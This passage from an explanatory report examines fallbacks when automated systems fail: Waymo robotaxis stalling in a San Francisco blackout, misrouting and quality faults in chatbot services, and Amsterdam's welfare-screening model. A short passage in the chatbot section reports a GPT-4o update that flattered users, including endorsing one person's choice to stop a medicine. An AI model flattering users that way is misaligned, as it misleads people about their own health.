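| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 PM | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 PM | Requests to remote agents rise far above normal |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car stops it on the way |
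| 5:28 PM | City staff first call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:43 PM | Dispatchers call about a Waymo car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service; city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6:00–8:00 PM | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars drove in the blackout area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff had to retrieve the car. The filing counts stops, and one car could stop several times, though some reports mention 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* adds that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

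San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and a stalled car held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets, because the cars still had to park or drive to a depot, often past more dark signals. Michigan Medicine could turn off its sepsis alerts without a comparable extra step.

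### Where Waymo and the city disagree

Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and calls the event a novel challenge. It says the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, and that delays began only when requests surged at about 5 PM. But The Voice of San Francisco reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, testified that problems with the cars began "almost immediately". The car at the substation gives her account some support, because it was in the way more than two hours before the surge, but one car doesn't show a general problem.

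Long waits on the hotline had also occurred before the blackout. The city says that during a June 2025 emergency, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

Waymo also argues that the 1,593 stops overstate its effect on traffic, because congestion or other drivers caused some of them. That is reasonable, but Waymo gives no figure for a normal Saturday and doesn't say how long the stops lasted. A car that waited two minutes before driving on and one that waited 30 both count among the 96%. The city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the Saturday before. It considers the 42 an undercount, because staff were too busy to record everything.

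The cars added little to the total volume of emergency calls. Dispatchers took 3,978 calls that day instead of the usual 2,785, and the city says the large majority had nothing to do with robotaxis. It also admits that it cannot cleanly separate the harm the cars caused from the harm the outage caused. Its main concern is what a larger fleet would do in a larger emergency, such as an earthquake. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for new rules to address.

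It is also unclear whether Waymo's own monitoring led to the suspension. According to Lightsource, Mayor Daniel Lurie says he called a Waymo chief executive that Saturday and asked for the cars to be removed. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that Waymo stopped the service after a message from Lurie.

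### Why a small pool of agents usually suffices

Each car decides separately whether to request help. This works well as long as the requests are independent, meaning that a request from one car doesn't make a request from another more likely. Suppose 3,000 cars each send one request every two hours on average, because of a badly parked lorry in one city or odd cones in another. The agents then receive about 25 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of about five. If each request takes a minute to answer, 70 agents can handle 70 a minute. This capacity is nine standard deviations above the average demand, so a car almost never has to wait.

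In a blackout, hundreds of cars request help for the same reason. If 829 cars each send one request every ten minutes, that makes 83 requests a minute. The other 2,171 cars still send 18, for a total of about 100. The agents clear 70 a minute, so the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 55 minutes, the time between the surge and the suspension, the backlog reaches 1,650. A new request then waits about 24 minutes (1,650 / 70).

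| Requests per minute | Backlog after 55 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Almost none | A few seconds at most |
| 80 | 550 | 8 minutes |
| 100 | 1,650 | 24 minutes |
| 140 | 3,850 | 55 minutes |

Near the limit, a small rise in requests greatly lengthens the wait. An increase of 25%, from 80 to 100 requests a minute, triples it.

The calculation overstates the backlog because a waiting car doesn't reach the next junction and send another request. Allowing for this, the response time would level off at about six minutes. But if an agent took two minutes instead of one to judge a crowded junction, it would level off at about 30 minutes.

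These rates are illustrative because Waymo treats the real ones as confidential. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help.

The published figures suggest that the number of dark signals cannot explain the delays by itself. If cars made all 7,000 crossings between noon and the suspension, they averaged about 20 a minute. If each crossing had led to one request that took a minute to answer, only about 20 agents would have been busy at a time. So the requests must have been bunched together, taken much longer to answer, or included other problems, such as the traffic jams. There may also have been far fewer than 70 agents available, since the pool serves every city and each agent can answer only the types of request they have trained for.

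In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspects that the way companies sort and assign requests can make things worse. He notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. If agents answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on a car that can't move until another one does. Helping the car at the front first could free several behind it. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had created a kind of triage system, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA.

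### What the car does while it waits

A late answer would do less harm if the car waited somewhere safe. Smith says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3, which covers vehicles that still need a person to take over. To count as Level 4, the car should keep moving safely or reach a safe stopping place without help.

Interiano writes that Aurora requires its driverless trucks to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no agent responds. Waymo's cars can also look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection. On 20 December, though, many cars apparently still had a connection and were waiting for someone to answer. A time limit on each question would cover both situations, but a car already in the middle of a junction may have nowhere to pull over.

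Another option is to reduce the number of cars before the agents fall behind. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that it tracks how busy its agents are in real time. If necessary, it brings in more agents, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available.

Waymo says it can also add agents when demand rises, but at the March hearing it could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). In the letter to Markey, Waymo explains that it needs fewer agents per mile as the cars improve. That makes sense when cars become unsure independently of one another. But a blackout can affect many cars at once, so the number of agents has to match the number of cars it can affect, which grows with the fleet in each city. By late 2026 Waymo had more than 4,000 cars.

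### An alarm on requests, and fewer questions

Requests for help are useful for monitoring because they need no labels and arrive within seconds. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic signals. Counting only these questions should give an earlier warning than counting all requests. Suppose the city normally produces two such questions an hour. Ten in ten minutes would be almost impossible by chance, but would add only one request a minute to a total of 25. Signals were dark from noon, so such an alert might have sounded hours before the general surge at 5 PM.

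An early alarm helps only if someone acts on it. In the queue above, 150 requests are waiting after five minutes and 1,650 after 55. Waymo could use the extra time to call in agents, stop accepting new trips, or park cars while traffic is still moving.

Waymo's other remedy is to tell its cars when a region is blacked out, so that they send fewer requests about dark signals. The cost rule for deferral supports this, because each request adds more total delay when the queue is longer. When 1,650 requests are waiting, removing the one at the front saves the others a combined 24 minutes.

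But it also removes a check. Waymo introduced the confirmations during its early deployment out of caution, and now wants cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively". The loss of safety depends on how often an agent stopped a car from making a mistake. If that happened once in 1,000 crossings, dropping every check would have allowed about seven mistakes in the 7,000 crossings that day. Waymo hasn't published that rate, so outsiders can't judge whether the change was worth it.

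The lost checks probably matter most at junctions where dark signals are not the only complication. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the blackout, and a car that assumed a four-way stop could drive against an officer's signals. In a later incident on a California freeway, a Waymo car came very close to a highway patrol officer after failing to detect some of the officer's hand motions, according to KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). Waymo could keep the checks for junctions where the car sees a person in the road and drop them elsewhere.

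### When the remote answer is wrong

A quick answer from remote assistance can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB is investigating this and similar incidents in Austin, and its findings are preliminary.

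The car was right to stop, and the fallback made the outcome worse. Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors show a cyclist there, but it has much less basis for rejecting advice it requested because it could not resolve the question itself.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent was wrong. Waymo assesses its agents on both correctness and handling time, and a long queue would put more pressure on them to answer quickly. Agents added quickly in an emergency could also give worse answers if they had less practice.

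### New rules and later stoppages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026, and the parts on emergency response took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and local officials can electronically order driverless cars out of an emergency zone, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that the cars then have two minutes to leave.

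The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on one call a great deal. It doesn't apply to questions from the cars, though, and a car stuck in a jam may be unable to leave a zone in two minutes. The rules also expand what companies must report about immobilised vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. But Hatlestad (2026) complains in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that in November 2026 Waymo was still redacting the length of its cars' stoppages from publicly available reports.

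Three days after the emergency rules took effect, Fourth of July traffic trapped Waymo cars until some ran out of battery (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*). Remote advice can't move a car with a flat battery, so roadside crews have to move it, and they are slower to arrive and harder to add at short notice.

KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 17 November 2026 after incidents in construction zones, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". The order effectively narrowed the cars' operational design domain to ordinary streets. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in all its markets. Remote assistance is a weaker fallback on a freeway because, as Andrew Hawkins of The Verge told KJZZ, a car at 70 mph may have only fractions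 of a second to respond.

The next day, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but cars still blocked flooded streets before it paused the service at about 11 AM. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, reports that when more storms approached, Waymo stopped all service in the city from 4 AM on 23 November, with no end date. Stopping before the rain avoids a surge of questions and gives the cars time to return to their depots on clear roads, but it also cancels every trip, including those on streets that would have stayed dry.

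## Chatbot services: routing between models, and faults that averages hide

Waymo cars refer uncertain cases to a person. The largest chatbot services have hundreds of millions of users, so they use software to redirect requests from one language model to another or from one group of servers to another. Because a bad answer still reads fluently, weeks can pass before anyone notices misrouted requests.

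A chatbot service makes two choices before answering a request, and users normally see neither. First, a router picks the model, perhaps a small, cheap one for a simple question and a large one for a hard one. Then a load balancer, software that spreads work across machines, picks a server pool (a group of machines with the same set-up). Anthropic, for example, runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and aims for equal quality on all of them.

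### Routers and cascades

A router has to choose before any model has answered. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, write the rule as picking the model m with the highest value of

r̂(x, m) − λ ĉ(x, m)

where x is the request, r̂ is the expected quality of the answer on a scale from 0 to 1, ĉ is its expected cost in dollars, and λ is the weight given to cost. Suppose λ is 10, and an answer costs $0.001 from a small model and $0.01 from a large one. If the router expects a quality of 0.80 from the small model and 0.92 from the large one, the values are 0.79 and 0.82, so the large model gets the request. If it expects 0.95 and 0.97, the values are 0.94 and 0.87, and the small model gets it.

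A cascade waits for the cheap model's answer before deciding. A scoring program rates that answer, and the service applies a threshold t:

- if s(x, a) ≥ t, keep the cheap model's answer a
- otherwise, send request x to the stronger model

Routing between chatbot models is a form of deferral in which the fallback is another model. If the cheap model costs c₁ per answer, the stronger one costs c₂, and the cascade passes a share d of requests to the stronger model, the average cost per request is c₁ + d × c₂.

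Suppose each request costs 1 unit on the cheap model and 10 on the stronger one, and the cascade passes 300 of 1,000 requests to the stronger model. The cascade costs 1,000 + 3,000 = 4,000 units, compared with 10,000 for using the stronger model throughout. If the cheap model is right on 665 of the 700 requests it keeps and the stronger model is right on 240 of the other 300, the cascade gets 905 right. The stronger model alone might get 920. But if the cascade passes more than 90% of requests to the stronger model, it costs more than using that model alone, and most users wait for two answers.

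### Tests on unfamiliar requests

Routers learn from past requests, so new kinds of requests are hard for them. Torti and colleagues tested routers on two public collections, leaving one type of task out of training each time. One simple router finds the 100 past requests closest in meaning to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. The table gives this router's average score, which is quality minus weighted cost.

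| | RouterBench (11 models) | SPROUT (13 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Always using the best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Router comparing requests by meaning | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Same router, comparing a language model's internal state | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

On unfamiliar tasks, the first router did no better than having no router. Most of the 100 neighbours (78% on RouterBench and 84% on SPROUT) came from a single other type of task. That type resembled the new task in topic or format but was seldom the best guide to which model would do well. The router in the last row instead compares the numbers produced when a language model partly processes each request.

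In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), two older routers scored 44.6% and 52.5% on three unseen tasks, well below the 64.5% that the largest model scored alone. The study's own router, which learns only from the results of the models it picks, scored 66.1%. *Router-R1* (2025) uses a language model as its router. After training on two sets of questions, the router still performed well on five others.

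Small changes in wording can also change which model a router picks. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 routers and tested whether they picked the same model after a paraphrase or a typing error. Many routers, including commercial ones, often switched models. Two users with the same question could therefore get answers of different quality.

Even on familiar tasks, the gains from routing are modest. In *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best routers were up to 4% more accurate than the best single model, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several routers did not beat that model, and OpenRouter, a commercial router, was 24.7% less accurate, though the comparison is a little unfair because OpenRouter chose from a different set of models. The routers did worst on questions where the choice of model mattered most. When at most three of 20 small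 models could answer a question, two of the leading routers were right only about a quarter of the time.

### When GPT-5's router failed

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose among four variants and an optional "thinking" mode for harder problems, according to VentureBeat. Part of the router, the autoswitcher, stopped working for much of a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025).

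Users cannot tell a broken router from a bad model. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman promised to show more clearly which model was answering and to make it easier to turn on thinking manually. He also promised to change the router's decision boundary, which determines which requests go to which model. Paying subscribers would be able to keep using the older GPT-4o as their own fallback.

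### Misrouted requests at Anthropic

That same month, Anthropic had a fault in the second choice, the one between server pools. It was preparing servers for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. From 5 August, some ordinary short requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

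| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The fault starts and misroutes about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| Early August | Some users complain of worse answers |
| 25–26 August | Two unrelated faults enter the service |
| Late August | Persistent complaints lead Anthropic to investigate |
| 29 August | A routine load-balancing change sends more short requests to the wrong servers |
| 31 August | The share reaches 16% in the worst hour |
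| 4 September | Anthropic deploys a fix for the routing |
| 18 September | The fix reaches the last platform, Amazon Bedrock |

The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong pool, follow-up messages would probably go there too. In this period, about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Others noticed nothing, so the reports contradicted one another.

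Of the two later faults, one occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes made a model discard the most probable next word. Each fault affected different models and platforms at different rates, so together they looked like random variation.

Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules, though reasonable, also kept engineers from seeing many of the conversations they needed, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

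### Why the average showed nothing

Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose correctly routed requests succeed 90% of the time and misrouted ones 50%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall success rate falls by 0.008 × 40, or 0.32 percentage points, to 89.68%. A test of 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is about four times the drop.

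The number of trials needed in each of two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference with a 5% false-alarm rate, is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small drops are extremely expensive to detect.

| Trials compared with normal service | Success rate | Trials per group |
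|---|---|---|
| All requests, 0.8% misrouted | 89.68% | 140,000 |
| All requests, 16% misrouted | 83.6% | 440 |
| Misrouted requests only | 50% | 17 |

The formula underestimates the number of trials needed for samples as small as the last one, and a stricter calculation gives about 25. Finding the fault therefore takes a few dozen trials at most in the faulty pool, compared with 140,000 when results are averaged across the whole service. Anthropic would not have needed to know in advance which pool was faulty. If it had sent about 3,000 test questions through the live service at random and recorded which pool answered each one, about 25 would have reached the faulty pool.

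### Complaints as a signal

Sticky routing made the fault worse for the users it affected, but it should also have made their complaints more informative. Suppose a million users send ten requests each, and anyone with five or more failures complains. At the normal success rate, about 1,600 users would complain by chance. If 0.8% of requests were independently misrouted to the faulty pool, that number would rise only to about 1,900. If instead 0.8% of users were stuck in the faulty pool for all ten requests, about 5,000 of those 8,000 users would complain, bringing the total to about 6,600.

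Real complaints are much noisier. Most dissatisfied users say nothing, others are influenced by what they read online, and Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation. A count of complaints also doesn't identify the cause. Anthropic says that reports of specific changes and examples of odd behaviour helped it isolate the faults.

User approval is a less reliable signal. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter its users, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). OpenAI said it had given too much weight to immediate feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. One person wrote that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. A service that tracked only ratings might have counted that answer as a success.

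### The decline of Claude Code in 2026

In March 2026, users again complained first, saying that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three separate changes.

| Start | Change | How it came to light | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Users said the tool felt less intelligent | 7 April |
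| 26 March | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Users reported forgetfulness and repetition; engineers took over a week to confirm the cause | 10 April |
| 16 April | A new instruction limited the length of answers | Broader tests, removing instructions line by line, showed a 3% drop | 20 April |

The first change was deliberate. Longer reasoning sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen, and internal tests had shown that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. More testing would probably have given the same result. Anthropic had misjudged how users valued speed against quality, and user complaints were the right evidence on that question.

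The second change was supposed to save money by clearing old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program cleared it again at every later step. Claude therefore kept working without a record of why it made its earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions where staff tried to reproduce it. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff and the public were using different builds of the program.

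By deleting the reasoning, the bug also prevented the service from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected. Charting how often resumed sessions reused stored text might have revealed the fault without anyone judging the answers.

The third change was a new instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 in a final answer. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing a decline. The 3% drop appeared only when Anthropic ran a wider set of tests during the investigation.

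Some users collected their own evidence. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model reads a file or runs a command. According to InfoQ, Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's account describes symptoms that closely match these findings, though it does not confirm every claim in the analysis. A provider could track counts like these for every version it releases, without needing labelled data.

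### Faults that announce themselves

Later incidents in 2026 show that a service reacts much faster when requests fail outright. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to return errors at 17:23 UTC on 16 June, and that a public notice followed at 17:29. An error message immediately marks a request as failed. The misrouted requests of 2025, by contrast, all returned an answer, and Anthropic took about three weeks to start investigating.

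Averages can hide even outright failures. On 29 July, a problem at an outside provider disrupted Fable 5, one of the models available in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) reports that the model's failure rate peaked at 21%, while the average across all Copilot requests was 0.006%. A peak and an average are not directly comparable, but someone watching only the overall average would have seen almost no sign of the problem. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status page for an October incident whose cause it does not give, states that its availability figures combine all models, subscription levels and types of error.

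A deliberate redirection can also look like a fault. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that if automated checks flag a programming request as a possible cyberattack, the service may send it to the less capable GPT-5.2, and that the checks sometimes flag legitimate work. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, one user described the tool becoming slower and behaving differently one afternoon in February, then turning on detailed logs and finding GPT-5.2 named as the model. This is a single report, but an on-screen notice would have told the user about the switch without a search through the logs.

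The fallback model can also change. Paying ChatGPT users who reach their message limit get a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI updated Luna on 29 October 2026 to give shorter, less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the updated version made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures. The subscribers' main model stayed the same, so testing only that model would have missed the decline.

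### Testing the live service by route

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users. The test questions have known answers, which ordinary requests lack. The tests have to pass through the same router and load balancer as users' requests, because a model can do well on a separate test machine while the live service misroutes requests.

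Splitting the results by route means recording the model, version, server pool and type of request for each answer, and comparing the groups. The type of request matters because the million-token servers may have worked well on the long requests they were meant for, so testing them only with those requests could have missed the fault.

As with control charts, comparing more groups produces more false alarms. A company with 20 pools could offset this by lowering the false-alarm rate for each pool from 5% to 0.25%. Each pool would then need a little over 40 trials instead of 25 to detect a fall from 90% to 50%, which is still only about 850 trials for the whole service. Tests that run all day also need a sequential method, like the betting test for chest X-rays.

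### Releasing a change gradually

In a gradual release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users, often called a canary group, and expands it if nothing goes wrong. If 1% of users have the new version, a fault in it reaches only that 1%. But because so few users are affected, the fault has almost no effect on the overall average, as with the misrouting in early August. Gradual release works only if the company compares the canary group directly with everyone else.

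Small declines still take many trials to detect. If the 3% drop in Claude Code's tests meant a fall from 90% to 87%, detecting it would take about 1,800 trials in each group. Anthropic already used canary groups before the 2025 faults, but they didn't prevent the faults.

The length of a trial matters as well as its size. The bug in idle sessions appeared only after a user had been away for an hour, so a short trial with constantly active testers would have missed it. In April 2026, Anthropic promised a soak period (a waiting period) and gradual release for any change that might reduce quality. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as the public.

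### Rolling back

Rollback returns all cases to the last version that worked. GitHub (2026) reports that a configuration error during a model update caused a Copilot outage on 13 January 2026. The outage began at 09:25 UTC, and errors peaked at 100% of requests. By 10:02, engineers had undone the change and the service was starting to recover.

Unlike a human fallback, an earlier version can usually run on the same servers and take every request at once, so no queue builds up like the one for Waymo's remote agents. The company also knows from experience how well the earlier version performs. Rolling back can therefore make sense before anyone has found the cause of a fault. In September 2025, Anthropic undid a change to Sonnet 4 because the same change had harmed another model, even though it had failed to reproduce the suspected fault in Sonnet 4.

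An earlier version of a model shares most of the current one's weaknesses, whereas a person can bring independent judgement and ask for missing information. Rolling back to it helps only if the update caused the problem. Rollback would not have helped Michigan Medicine in April 2020, because the patients had changed, not the sepsis model. A company also cannot roll back a fault at its supplier. GitHub (2026) reports that when an outside provider returned errors for one Copilot model in July 2026, the service automatically rerouted the traffic instead.

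A rollback may also bring back an old problem. The fault that made Claude discard the most probable word came from an update meant to fix an earlier bug properly. Engineers had removed a temporary workaround from December 2024, which had been hiding a deeper error. The rollback restored the workaround, and Anthropic then replaced the faulty calculation with an exact but slightly slower one.

Rollback also doesn't correct the answers users have already received. Code that Claude Code wrote while it was losing track of its own reasoning may still be in users' projects, and someone has to find and check it.

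## Welfare, child protection and veterans' claims: comparing the tool with caseworkers

A government office that switches off an AI tool usually returns the work to caseworkers, and it seldom knows how accurate they are, whereas a company that rolls back a chatbot knows how well the earlier version worked. Amsterdam did measure its caseworkers' accuracy when it built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate.

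### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators, who can request bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), part of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city wanted Smart Check to do the initial screening instead, flag fewer people and be right more often.

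The model scored each application on 15 items, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged those scoring above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

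The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
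| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The measures conflict because the two groups differed in this sample. The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of the others were worth investigating. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

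To reduce the gap, the team reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others, and it did the opposite among the remaining applications. The model therefore learned a weaker link between non-Western nationality and errors, and the gap almost disappeared in a new test. But the gap between parents and other applicants widened.

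The city also checked its caseworkers for bias. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the original model had wrongly flagged more men and non-Dutch applicants.

### The 2023 pilot

In spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. The journalists report that it flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. The model's bias had reversed and was now in the same direction as the caseworkers' bias.

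The city's own summary, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

The accounts even differ on whether there was a proper comparison. The article that Pulitzer Center republished describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first look. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the public Algorithm Register may explain the difference. Once the model had flagged an application, an employee checked it. Such a check can catch wrong flags, but it can't show which applications a caseworker would have chosen independently.

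The excess flags were probably easy to fix. Applications worth investigating were so common in the training data that the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants, and Lighthouse Reports believes the city could easily have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 5% of the men and 6.1% of the women, it wrongly flagged 40 men and 49 women, a difference of about one standard error. By the sample-size formula used for the chatbot tests, the city would need about 6,800 applications from each group to detect such a gap reliably, which together is more than eight times the pilot's total. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing, but that might not have been enough.

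In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Some critics had opposed the model regardless of its test results. A council of benefit recipients and advocates argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so profiling every applicant was disproportionate.

The work went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had already found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls this "a bit like no decision". Stopping was reasonable if a new tool must be shown to work before it affects people's income, but the pilot did not establish that applicants would be treated better without the tool.

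### Comparing both on the same applications

A stronger design would have had the model and the caseworkers judge the same applications separately, with neither seeing the other's answer. Investigators would then examine every application that either had flagged, without knowing which. The results for 1,600 applications might look like this:

| | Applications | Worth investigating | Wrongly flagged |
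|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Only the model flags | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| Only the caseworker flags | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The model's record is hard to judge without a comparison to caseworkers. It is wrong on 76 of 140 flags (54%), which seems high, but more than half of Amsterdam's ordinary investigations also find nothing. Caseworkers find 65 applications worth investigating and the model finds 64, but caseworkers wrongly flag only 45 people. The model therefore causes 31 more needless investigations without finding any more applications that merit one.

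The tool and the caseworkers make the same mistakes in the first row, so the whole difference between them comes from the second and third. The gap between 56 and 25 is more than three standard errors, so 1,600 applications are enough here. The Spanish mammography trial used a paired design for similar reasons. Investigators would also have to check a random sample of the applications that neither the tool nor the caseworkers flagged, to estimate how many errors both miss.

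### Returning only some applications to caseworkers

A tool may do worse than caseworkers for one group and better for another, in which case the city could redirect only the first group's applications. But the right comparison is between the tool and the caseworkers within each group. Suppose both find the same number of real problems, and wrongly flag these shares of applicants:

| | Model | Caseworkers |
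|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Men | 5.0% | 3.0% |

The model is biased against women, yet sending women's applications to caseworkers would cause more needless investigations of women. Only men would benefit from a switch to caseworkers. This could easily happen in a city like Amsterdam, where the caseworkers also wrongly flagged more women than men.

Sorting applicants by gender would itself be unequal treatment. A redirection rule based on a feature of the application, such as missing proof of income, would be easier to defend if it captured the same weakness in the tool. As with control charts, more comparisons produce more false alarms, so a city should confirm that a gap also appears in new applications before it changes who handles them.

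### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Caseworkers provide an independent comparison only if they don't simply follow the tool. Automation bias, or undue trust in a tool's output, can lead to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong flag.

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offered a rare chance to look for both. Staff at the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses a family's records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For some families, a database fault replaced the real values fed into the model with zeros, so staff saw the wrong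 score.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and decided, using data on 11,802 reports. The tool clearly influenced staff. The share of reports they investigated in the highest-risk group rose from 58% to 71% after the tool was introduced, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

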